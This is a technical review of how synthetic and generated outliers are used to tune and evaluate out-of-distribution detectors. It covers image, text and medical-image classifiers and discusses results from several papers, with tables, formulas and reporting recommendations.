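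For checkpoints chosen without outliers, the paper gives only curves, not exact values. AUROC peaks at intermediate checkpoints, and longer training does not reliably improve it. Kong and Ramanan tested whether checkpoints that were better at separating real from generated images were also better at separating known from novel classes. They found no correlation over 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on any of three datasets, and concluded that generated data are not enough for selecting a checkpoint.

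A second experiment used different outliers for selection and testing. All 200 Tiny ImageNet classes were known, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and the street scenes of Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC of the pixel version.

| Outliers used for selection | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
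| MNIST | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 91.1 |
| Cityscapes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 99.9 |

The checkpoint selected on CIFAR-10 was nearly perfect on three sets but close to chance on handwritten digits, which a checkpoint selected on SVHN detected almost perfectly. Natural outliers can therefore also lead to a bad choice, and a researcher with only CIFAR-10 photographs would not have noticed. The feature version was safer, and its lowest value was 93.4%. The task was easy for both versions in one respect, because all four outlier sets come from different collections than Tiny ImageNet and had to be resized to 64 by 64 pixels.

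The problem with the last checkpoint seems to occur only when training without natural outliers. When Kong and Ramanan also added natural outliers to the training loss in this experiment, they used the last checkpoint, and the feature version still averaged 98.4%.

### Choosing one number in LogitGap

Synthetic outliers were good enough for tuning in a more recent paper. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called LogitGap. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest, $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and measures how far the top one stands above the next few. With the sign reversed so that a higher score means OOD, it is

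$$S_{gap}(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} \big(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\big)$$

The only setting is $N$, the number of logits to include. A small $N$ discards useful information, while a large $N$ adds logits for classes unrelated to the image, and these logits differ little between ID images and outliers.

To choose $N$, they take 100 ID images, compute their features and mix pairs from different classes:

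$$v = 0.3\, h(x_i) + 0.7\, h(x_j) + \beta\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The generated outliers are mixed feature vectors, so like the virtual outliers of VOS, they have no pixel artifacts. Mixing makes the logits flatter, as they tend to be for natural outliers. For example, if the logits are linear in the features and two images have logits of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), mixing their features 30:70 without noise gives logits of (3, 7, 0). The average gap between the top logit and the other two falls from 10 to 5.5. The noise weight $\beta$ is 0.8 for ImageNet and 0 for ID sets of only 10 or 20 classes.

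The method then picks the $N$ that maximizes the difference in average gap between the ID images and the synthetic outliers. The table compares this choice with the $N$ that the same criterion gives on natural outliers. The classifier is CLIP, which assigns each image to the closest of ImageNet's thousand class names. FPR95 counts ID images as positives. ImageNet-OOD is a hand-checked set of 637 other classes.

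| Natural outliers | $N$, synthetic | $N$, natural | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, natural | FPR95, synthetic | FPR95, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 88 | 100 | 76.51 | 76.51 | 77.42 | 77.22 |
| ImageNet-O | 88 | 110 | 81.45 | 81.50 | 71.95 | 71.60 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 88 | 90 | 80.27 | 80.27 | 75.40 | 75.39 |

Tuning on synthetic outliers instead of natural ones lowered AUROC by at most 0.05 points and raised FPR95 by at most 0.35 points. However, $N$ was easy to tune. Fixing it at 200, a fifth of the number of classes, gave an average FPR95 of 75.18, compared with 74.92 for the tuned value. Liang and colleagues adopted this fixed rule because it worked well on natural outliers, so it isn't entirely independent of them.

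The selection criterion can also miss the best result even when synthetic and natural outliers agree. On NINCO, an $N$ of around 400 lowers FPR95 to 76.40, but the criterion doesn't select this $N$ with either kind of outlier. FPR95 depends on how much the scores overlap, which the difference between average gaps doesn't measure.

### Holding out known classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, started from the observation that natural tuning sets disagree. When they tuned the same detectors on different sets from the OpenOOD benchmark, FPR95 varied enough to change the ranking of the detectors. Their alternative uses only the classifier's own training data and treats some known classes as if they were novel:

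1. Choose $M$ known classes at random and set them aside. For CIFAR-10, $M$ runs from 1 to 5.
2. Train a new network of the same architecture on the remaining classes. The held-out classes are now outliers for this network.
3. Repeat this with different random choices, ten times for each $M$ on CIFAR-10, to get $R$ networks.
4. For each network, draw $S$ tuning sets that contain equal numbers of ID images and held-out images.
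5. Find the detector settings with the highest average AUROC:

$$\phi_M^* = \arg\max_\phi \frac{1}{RS} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi)$$

   The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the settings tried so far which one to try next.

6. Draw new tuning sets, measure the AUROC of $\phi_M^*$ again for each $M$, and keep the settings from the $M$ with the highest value.
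7. Use these settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

The held-out images are natural photographs with the same size and processing history as the in-distribution (ID) data, so traces left by an image generator cannot affect which setting works best. But the procedure takes a lot of compute, requiring 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10.

Another weakness of step 6 is that each $M$ gets its own tuning sets, so a high AUROC may only mean that those held-out classes were easy to detect. The results for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, are consistent with this. For three of the five detectors, the reported settings came from tuning with 10 held-out classes, which gave the lowest average AUROC on natural outliers of the four options (tied with 20 in one case). The loss was less than 1 point each time.

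Mondal and colleagues compared their method with two cheaper sources of tuning outliers. One is Gaussian noise, with every pixel drawn from a normal distribution around mid-grey. The other is adversarially perturbed ID images, made by changing each pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classification loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

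They tried three noise levels and three values of $\epsilon$, and chose among them as in step 6.

The next table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over the two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. ReAct clips large features at a limit, and ASH sets small features to zero. VRA and PLF reshape the features with piecewise linear functions, which have more settings. In the last column, the tuning outliers are Tiny ImageNet images reserved for that purpose.

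| Detector | Settings | Gaussian noise | Perturbed ID images | Held-out classes | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| ASH | 1 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| VRA | 3 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| PLF | 7 | 69.1 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 80.8 |

The nearest-neighbour score performs almost the same whichever outliers are used to tune it, even if they are noise, which looks nothing like a photograph of a new class. VRA does 16 points worse when tuned on noise than on natural outliers. A detector with more settings can fit peculiarities of the noise that natural outliers don't share, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct has only one setting and still does 7 points worse here. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, however, noise was the best of the three artificial sources for tuning ReAct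 on four of five test sets.

Held-out classes work almost as well as natural outliers for tuning in this table, but less well elsewhere. The three detectors with one setting lose at most 1.7 points of average AUROC across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet. VRA loses up to 3.0 points and PLF up to 3.4, so the paper's description of the results as "generally comparable" is a little generous. The paper also reports that the method gives the best PLF result on all five ImageNet test sets with a ResNet-50, but its table shows this for only three.

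On ImageNet, tuning PLF on held-out classes instead of natural images raises its near-OOD average by 1.3 points and lowers its far-OOD average by 3.4. Held-out ImageNet classes resemble the remaining ones, so tuning on them probably favours settings that suit near-OOD data. The natural images also have an advantage on far-OOD data because they come from OpenImage-O, which is one of the far-OOD test sets.

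### What could reconcile the results

None of these papers tests why synthetic outliers worked for LogitGap and failed for OpenGAN, so any explanation is an inference. One likely reason is that LogitGap's performance changes gradually with $N$, so a nearly correct $N$ works almost as well as the best one. Near a smooth peak, the loss in performance grows with the square of the error in $N$. If an $N$ that is 10 too low lowers performance by 0.1 points, one that is 20 too low lowers it by about 0.4. GAN checkpoints have no such order, so one saved shortly before or after the best may be much worse.

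Another likely reason is that OpenGAN's synthetic outliers came from the generator its discriminator had trained against, whereas LogitGap's mixed features played no part in training CLIP. A checkpoint's success on OpenGAN's outliers shows how well the discriminator is doing against that generator, but it is little evidence of how well it would detect apples. Kong and Ramanan didn't try selecting a checkpoint with outliers from an independent source, such as mixed features or another generator, which might have worked better.

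Held-out classes don't depend on the detector's design and contain no generator traces. They work well for tuning detectors with one setting, but less reliably for those with several. None of the three papers tuned a detector on images from a diffusion model. For such images, a same-source comparison might keep generator traces from changing the best setting, if the interaction is small.

For a detector with one or two settings, a reasonable check is to plot AUROC against each setting for two unrelated stand-ins, such as held-out classes and mixed features. If both curves are flat around the same value, the exact choice matters little. If they peak in different places, or if the choice is between checkpoints, it is worth collecting natural outliers from more than one source. A small number may be enough. In an experiment on street scenes, Kong and Ramanan used ten images to choose the training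 weight of generated examples, and results on those ten images closely followed those on 500 test images.

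## Testing detectors on generated outliers

Generated outliers are good enough for tuning if they lead researchers to a good setting, but a test has to show which of several detectors is better, or how many outliers a detector will miss. Mukhoti and colleagues report that detectors which do well on their near-OOD GAN images also do well on natural benchmarks, and conclude that researchers might not need a separate outlier set. This would be most useful for a new kind of data for which nobody has collected outliers.

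### Thirty-two detectors on ImageNet

For ImageNet, their 2022 preprint used four vision transformers (ViTs), each scored with MSP and softmax entropy. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The later published version adds two convolutional networks and three scores: energy, the largest logit, and the entropy of the averaged prediction of five copies of a network, called "ensemble" below. The convolutional networks also have a Mahalanobis score, which makes 32 detectors. The table shows the AUROC of seven of them.

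| Network | Score | Generated | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Ensemble | 88.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | MSP | 82.6 | 90.7 | 64.1 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | Energy | 83.0 | 92.8 | 62.1 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | Energy | 83.2 | 85.6 | 63.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | MSP | 74.2 | 76.0 | 53.4 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Ensemble | 60.1 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
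| ResNet-50 | MSP | 53.4 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 61.4 |

Mukhoti and colleagues show the agreement in plots, but their full table also allows a calculation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the position of each detector on two outlier sets. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of detector $i$, and there are $n$ detectors without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

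The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The next table shows the lowest and highest correlations between the generated set and the four natural sets. The last row compares the natural sets with each other.

| Detectors | Number | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViTs only | 20 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ViTs without the strongest, ViT-L/16 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
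| ViTs without ensembles | 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ViTs only, natural sets against each other | 20 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gap between ViTs and convolutional networks inflates the correlations in the first row. On every set except Species, the worst ViT beats the best convolutional network by more than 11 points. A test that separated the two families but ranked the detectors within each at random would still have an expected correlation of 0.70.

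The values for the convolutional networks are also suspiciously low. A ResNet-50 with MSP scores 58.2% on OpenImage-O here, but Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured 84.85% for the same combination. The network or the image preparation probably differed, so the results for the 12 convolutional detectors only weakly support the claim.

The 20 ViT detectors are better evidence. Their ranking on the generated set matches their ranking on a natural set about as well as the rankings on two natural sets match each other, and neither ViT-L/16 nor the ensembles account for this. Within each of the six networks, the scores have exactly the same order on all five sets, so the rankings disagree only about detectors that use different networks. With the energy score, for example, ViT-L/32 beats ViT-B/32 by 7 points on ImageNet-O but is slightly behind it on the generated images.

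The twenty detectors are built from four networks, so their results are not all independent. Some values also changed between the two versions of the paper, by up to 7 points on ImageNet-O, which is more than many of the gaps that determine the ranking.

### When natural sets disagree

The order of the scores in this table was easy to match because it was the same on all four natural sets. The order often varies across other natural sets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID data and natural outliers, with Tiny ImageNet among the outlier sets. Without tuning on outliers, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs and lost on 4, and no detector beat another on all 16. When they trained the networks on only a tenth of the ID images, ODIN won on 13 pairs.

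In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found something similar for ImageNet. For one ViT, the best detector was ViM on the older outlier sets but the Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, their hand-checked set. When natural benchmarks rank detectors differently, a generated set can't match all of their rankings.

The preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues contains a harder case of this kind. It reports results for softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis distance on ten networks, six convolutional and four ViTs, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. In each case, the near natural set is the other CIFAR dataset. The table counts the networks on which the Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than softmax entropy.

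| ID data | Near natural set | SVHN | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The winner on the generated images is also the winner on the near natural set in 16 of the 20 cases, and on SVHN in 17. The two natural sets have the same winner in only 13. In several cases the margin is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the generated set again seems to predict the winner on a natural set no worse than a second natural set does.

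Testing on generated outliers can still miss a large difference between detectors. On a Wide Residual Network trained on CIFAR-100, entropy scores 80.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 73.4% when the outliers come from CIFAR-10. On the generated images, they score 62.2% and 62.4%, respectively.

Similar networks are harder to rank than detection scores. With entropy as the score on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the generated set and CIFAR-100 is 0.82 over all ten networks, but 0.43 among the six convolutional ones and 0 among the four ViTs. The correlation between two natural sets, SVHN and CIFAR-100, is also low, at 0.09 on the six convolutional networks. Any one of these tests would therefore be of little help in choosing between a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-110.

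On MNIST, four networks using the entropy score all come close to the maximum AUROC on the natural test, reaching 98.9 to 99.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On the generated digits, their AUROC ranges more widely, from 65.3 to 73.2%, and the top two networks switch places. It is unclear from these data whether the wider spread is meaningful, because there is no equally hard natural set to compare it with.

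### Are the images biased toward ensembles?

Mukhoti and colleagues trained their generator to produce images on which an ensemble disagrees, then kept only those with mutual information between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This could favour the ensemble detectors. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never lower than its mutual information, so every image in the CIFAR-10 set has an averaged-prediction entropy of at least 0.2 for the ensemble that selected it, even if each network in that ensemble predicts a single class with complete certainty. The output of a single network may therefore give no indication that the image is an outlier.

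Two factors could reduce this advantage. The upper limit removes the images on which the selecting ensemble disagrees most, which an ensemble detector would detect most easily. The selecting ensemble also combines different architectures, while each tested ensemble consists of five networks with the same architecture. Five ResNets may therefore agree on an image even if a ResNet and a VGG network disagree on it.

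The published AUROC values can be used to check whether the selection favours ensembles. If it does, ensembles should gain more over single networks on the generated images than on natural ones. The table gives the average gain, in AUROC points, over the entropy score of a single network. Each average covers six networks (only the convolutional ones for CIFAR).

| ID data | Gain on natural outliers | Gain on generated outliers |
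|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3 (CIFAR-100), 4.6 (SVHN) | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8 (CIFAR-10), 2.7 (SVHN) | 1.1 |
| ImageNet | 4.6 (Textures) to 9.8 (Species) | 6.1 |

The results show no sign of a consistent bias for or against ensembles. Ensembles gain more on generated images than on natural ones for CIFAR-10, less for CIFAR-100, and about the same for ImageNet. Even the CIFAR-10 result may only reflect that single networks have more room to improve on harder images, since the ensembles close 31% of the distance to a perfect AUROC on the generated set and 32% on CIFAR-100.

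It is less certain that the generated images are outliers at all. Mukhoti and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images to a new ensemble and found that its predictions mostly did not match the intended class. But a generated "cat" that looks like a dog would also fail to match, and it would not be an outlier, because dog is a known class. On CIFAR-100, the single convolutional networks using entropy reach only 51 to 64% on the generated images. These values could be low because the images are outliers that are hard to recognise, or because they show known classes. Inspecting 400 random images by hand, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for natural sets, would help to tell these explanations apart.

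### Why agreement in ranking doesn't validate the scores

Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so a high correlation doesn't establish that a detector scoring 88.6% on generated outliers will score about the same on natural ones. The ViT-L/16 ensemble scores 88.6% on generated outliers, but 77.3% on Species and 99.2% on Textures, its lowest and highest scores on natural outliers.

Subtracting a fixed correction doesn't work either, because the gap varies between detectors. Among the 20 ViT detectors, AUROC is 1.8 to 9.9 points higher on ImageNet-O than on the generated images. Mukhoti and colleagues state that their generated ImageNet images are harder than every natural set except Species, but five of the 12 convolutional detectors in their table score slightly higher on the generated images than on ImageNet-O.

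The generator itself could shift the scores without changing their order. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues used BigGAN with a modified loss. In the ResNet-50 results of Guille-Escuret and colleagues, ordinary BigGAN images shifted MSP and energy by almost the same amount, which would preserve their ranking. GradNorm shifted in the opposite direction and might well have broken the agreement, but it isn't among the 32 detectors. Measuring the shift would require a comparison with images of known classes from the same generator, and the paper reports no scores for such images.

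Agreement between logit-based scores on ViTs is therefore a reason to trust the generated set for ranking other detectors of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about detectors that use gradients or early layers, and almost no evidence of how many natural outliers a threshold will miss.

### Searching for the outlier that a detector accepts

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator to test detectors. Its protocol, Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), searches for the generated outlier that a detector most confidently classifies as ID. A fixed test set of house numbers, for example, can't contain every combination of colour, angle and font, and a detector might fail on one that is missing.

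EvG starts with a StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic images, trained on the natural outliers. The GAN turns a list of 64 numbers $z$ into an image $g(z)$. EvG then defines a probability distribution over these lists that favours images with a low detector score $S$:

$$p(z) \propto e^{-S(g(z))/T}$$

It draws from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends more time where the probability is high:

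1. Start at a random $z$ and compute the detector score of its image.
2. Propose a new point $z'$ by adding a little Gaussian noise to $z$.
3. Move to $z'$ with probability $\min\big(1,\, e^{(S(g(z)) - S(g(z')))/T}\big)$, and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and keep the image with the lowest score along the way.

The walk always accepts a proposal that lowers the score. With $T = 1$, it accepts a proposal that raises the score by 1 with 37% probability, so it can leave a region where every small step raises the score. When Yoon and colleagues tried coordinate descent, which changes one number at a time, it got stuck in such regions. The search needs only the detector's score, so it works even when the detector's internals are unknown. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 walks per detector.

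Another version of the search uses no GAN and instead rotates, shifts and stretches real outliers or changes their colours. The table gives AUROC for five detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last three columns cover only the worst images the search found. Outlier exposure uses MSP, SSD measures Mahalanobis distance in features learned without labels, and ATOM trains on difficult outliers and adversarial changes.

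| Detector | SVHN test images | Rotated or shifted | Recoloured | GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| SSD | 98.9 | 63.1 | 93.6 | 47.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

On the ordinary test images, these detectors score within 1 point of each other, but the search shows that they fail in different ways. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pink and cyan images. On a second outlier set, the celebrity portraits of CelebA, SSD kept accepting blonde white women, and another detector accepted faces with a particular expression. Three detectors trained to withstand tiny changes to individual pixels fell to between 57 and 75% when the search could rotate, shift and stretch the house numbers. CSI did best on these altered house numbers, probably because its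 training already includes similar changes.

Images that fooled one detector often fooled others of similar design. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work very differently, could detect each other's worst cases. This suggests that combining two unlike detectors might catch some outliers that either one alone would miss.

### A worst case is not an average

A detector can do very badly in such a search without having any unusual weakness. Suppose ID scores and outlier scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are 0 and 3 respectively. The AUROC is then 98.3%. If someone draws 2,000 outliers at random and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score will be about −0.4 on average. Repeating this many times and testing the same detector only on the images kept gives an AUROC of about 35%. Drawing more outliers each time would lower this figure further.

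The GAN column in the table therefore shows that certain failures exist, but not what share of house numbers a detector would rank correctly in use. Every such result should include the number of steps, because a detector that scores 62% after 2,000 steps is very different from one that scores 62% after 200,000.

The drop in AUROC from test images to GAN images also combines the effect of the search with the effect of the generator. AUROC on random samples from the same GAN would separate the two, but Yoon and colleagues don't report it. They found that the search sometimes reaches points where the GAN produces noise instead of a realistic picture, and they kept these images because noise isn't ID either. A detector that accepts such an image has made a mistake, but natural variation in house numbers didn't cause it.

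The worst cases preserve much of the detector ranking. Over the 11 detectors that did well on SVHN, the rank correlation between the ordinary test images and the GAN search is 0.81, and for CelebA it is 0.88. Scores can still differ greatly when the rank correlation is high. In one of these comparisons, the Mahalanobis AUROC falls from 99.3% to 16.9%.

However, the ranking doesn't carry over well to other outliers. The correlation is only 0.36 between the two natural sets and 0.20 between the CelebA search and the SVHN test images. Generated outliers seem to produce the same ranking as the natural set used to train their generator. EvG can therefore extend a natural outlier set but can't replace one.

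### Synthetic unit tests

Generated tests can also be very simple. Along with NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 kinds of synthetic image that any good detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey pictures. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on individual parts of a program. A broken camera or a covered lens could produce such images.

Each test has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet files, so that differences in file handling don't reveal the outliers. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of its images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs. If black images were averaged with the 64 classes of NINCO, a complete failure on them would raise the mean FPR95 by at most 1.5 points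 and would be easy to overlook.

The table shows FPR95 on four of the tests. "Pre-trained" means that the network first learned from the larger ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, pre-trained | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ViT, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
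| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |

With these kinds of networks, ViM is clearly better than MSP on photographs. Its mean FPR95 on NINCO is lower by about 19 points for the two ViTs pre-trained only on ImageNet-21K, and by 6 and 17 points for the two pre-trained ConvNeXt models. But ViM accepts every white image, which MSP never does. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. Two detectors that use the cosine of the angle between feature vectors failed several tests on only 7 networks.

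The unit tests are useful because they reveal specific failures that a photographic test misses. They should not be judged by whether they rank detectors as photographs do, since there would be little reason to run them if the rankings were identical. Nor does a black square need to resemble a natural outlier. However, passing all 17 tests is weak evidence that a detector will recognize novel objects. MSP passes all four tests in the table, but its mean FPR95 on NINCO is about 50% with the same kinds of network.

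The ConvNeXt results also show why it is useful to keep similar tests separate. ViM accepts almost none of the single-colour images but all of the black ones, so a test with random colours would have missed the problem.

### What to report with a generated test

The natural comparison that a generated test needs depends on what the test is supposed to establish.

| Generated test | What it can establish | What to report with it |
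|---|---|---|
| Random samples of supposed novel classes | A ranking, for detectors similar to those already checked | The same detectors on at least two cleaned natural sets, and the rank correlations |
| Generated novel classes against generated known classes | Whether the detector separates the two when the generator is the same | A small set of natural outliers from the same classes, to measure the interaction |
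| Worst-case search | That the detector accepts certain outliers | The natural set behind the generator, random samples from the same generator, and the number of search steps |
| Unit tests | Whether the detector rejects a specific kind of faulty input | Mean FPR95 on natural outliers, in a separate column |

For a claim about rankings, the following steps would have made the evidence above easier to judge.

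1. Include detectors that work in different ways, with at least one that uses features, one that uses gradients and one that uses only the logits. Choose natural sets on which some of these detectors change places. If all natural sets agree, the generated set has an easy task.

2. Calculate the correlation within each family of networks as well as over all of them, and give the correlation between the natural sets as a yardstick. A value of 0.85 is good if two natural sets reach 0.82 and disappointing if they reach 0.95.

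3. Repeat the calculation without the strongest network and over several training runs. Gaps smaller than the variation between runs shouldn't count for or against the generated set.

4. Name every network that helped to make or select the images. If a tested detector is among them or closely resembles one, report its results separately. The same applies to natural sets, since the creators of ImageNet-O selected photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

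5. Inspect a random sample of the generated images and give the share that shows a known class. Without this number, a low AUROC could mean a weak detector or a faulty test.

6. Keep generated and natural results out of a common average. An average of 88.6% on generated images and 99.2% on Textures estimates nothing that a user of the detector would encounter.

If no natural outliers are available, a test on generated outliers can still help compare similar detectors and find failures. However, its AUROC and FPR95 describe performance only on images from that generator. Supporting a safety limit such as "misses at most one outlier in twenty" requires testing on natural outliers.

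## Text, medical images and street scenes

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs of a single object or scene. In text, a generator could leave traces in the length, layout and phrasing instead of a grid in the pixels. In medical images, two diseases can look more alike than a cat and a truck do. In a street scene, the outlier takes up a small part of the picture, and everything else is familiar.

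### Outliers written by a language model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model Llama 3 70B Instruct to write training outliers for two text classifiers. One sorts reader comments from news sites (Civil Comments) into toxic and non-toxic. The other labels a language model's answers to questions about unethical behaviour as harmful or not, using answers from one category of the BeaverTails collection.

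To produce near-OOD data, Llama 3 receives some ID texts in its prompt and writes related ones, such as film reviews with the same sentiment as the comments. It produces far-OOD data in two steps. For example, it first writes ten maths questions, then uses them as examples to write more questions with answers. A filter removes invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts.

The detector is a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, with one output for each of the two known classes and a third for outliers. For each pair of datasets, Abbas and colleagues trained one detector on synthetic outliers and another on a similar number of texts from the original OOD dataset. They tested both on other texts from that OOD dataset. The table gives FPR95 with ID texts as positives. "No outliers" is the best result from four scores, including MSP and energy, applied to a classifier trained only on ID data.

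| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | Synthetic outliers | Original outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Answers | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
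| Answers | Python problems (MBPP) | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answers | Sex, drugs and weapons (BeaverTails) | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Answers | Discrimination and hate speech (BeaverTails) | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

On the maths and Python problems, synthetic outliers work as well as original ones. The paper counts a 0.2-point difference as a win for synthetic outliers, but that is only three of 1,319 maths problems. Almost any cue, such as digits or indented code, would separate these pairs, so the results are weak evidence of the quality of the generated text.

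On the closer pairs, the original outliers are better by 8 to 34 points, though synthetic ones are still better than none. Training on outliers can also lower the classifier's accuracy on the known classes. When the outliers were the questions about sex, drugs and weapons, that accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9% with synthetic outliers and to 73.5% with original ones.

Both kinds of training had an advantage, because the original outliers come from the same dataset as the test and the prompts name the test's topic. The experiment therefore compares real and generated examples of an expected kind of outlier, and is weaker evidence about unexpected ones. In another test, a detector trained on synthetic toxic statements and maths problems had an FPR95 of 0 on Python problems, which it had never seen, but this pair is again easy to tell apart.

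### Cues in length, layout and phrasing

A text detector can learn shortcuts too. The prompt for maths problems has Llama 3 put four hash signs before each final answer, which is GSM8K's own format. A detector that sees the answers could flag any text with four hash signs, which would work on GSM8K but fail on maths problems from a textbook. Length could also be a shortcut if Llama 3's reviews are usually longer than readers' comments, since the filter removes only extreme cases.

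In text, the closest counterpart to a decoder trace is probably phrasing. Researchers train classifiers to recognise text written by language models, and *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) criticises this approach for treating human writing as one coherent distribution. A detector trained on human comments and machine-written reviews could make the same mistake and accept a film review as in-distribution because a person wrote it.

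Tests on ToxiGen cannot reveal this failure, because its "original" texts are also machine-generated. Machine-like phrasing might even help a detector there. ToxiGen also has no novel class in the usual sense, since its statements are either toxic or harmless, like the comments. Of the 86 test statements that the detector wrongly accepted as toxic comments, 77 were in fact toxic.

The BeaverTails pairs are more informative because the known and novel questions come from the same collection, so a detector can't separate them by the collection's overall style. Synthetic outliers did worst there. A detector that relied on Llama 3's phrasing would produce this result, but so would topics that are hard to separate. Even the detector trained on original outliers accepts half of the texts about discrimination and hate speech, and some BeaverTails questions fit more than one category.

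Abbas and colleagues describe no control for length, layout or phrasing. They show Llama 3 some ID comments, which may bring its style closer to that of the comments, but they don't measure whether it does. A simple check, similar to the smoothness score for images, would be a classifier that receives only the length, digits and punctuation of each text. They could also have Llama 3 write new toxic and non-toxic comments and count how many the detector flags as outliers.

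### Medical images: inliers and outliers in different spaces

Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023) found in *Know Your Space* that established ways of synthesising outliers often failed on medical images. They trained classifiers on ten datasets, including skin lesions (ISIC2019), colorectal tissue, blood cells and CT scans of organs. They tested these classifiers separately on novel classes, mostly diseases or tissue types left out of training, and on different kinds of images, such as knee X-rays given to a skin-lesion classifier.

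Their alternative also trains the network on synthetic inliers, artificial examples that it should accept. They create the inliers in feature space and the outliers in pixel space.

To make inliers, the method fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, draws 10,000 vectors and keeps one from the low-probability edge of the distribution. VOS produces nearly the same vectors but treats them as outliers. The pixel-space outliers are badly damaged training images, made without a generative model. The method either distorts an image and shuffles it in 16 tiles, or passes it through a large random filter.

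The loss then pushes the energy $E$ of a synthetic inlier $v$ below −20 and that of an outlier $x'$ above −7:

$$\mathcal{L}_{in} = \max\big(0,\, E(v) + 20\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{out} = \max\big(0,\, -7 - E(x')\big)^2$$

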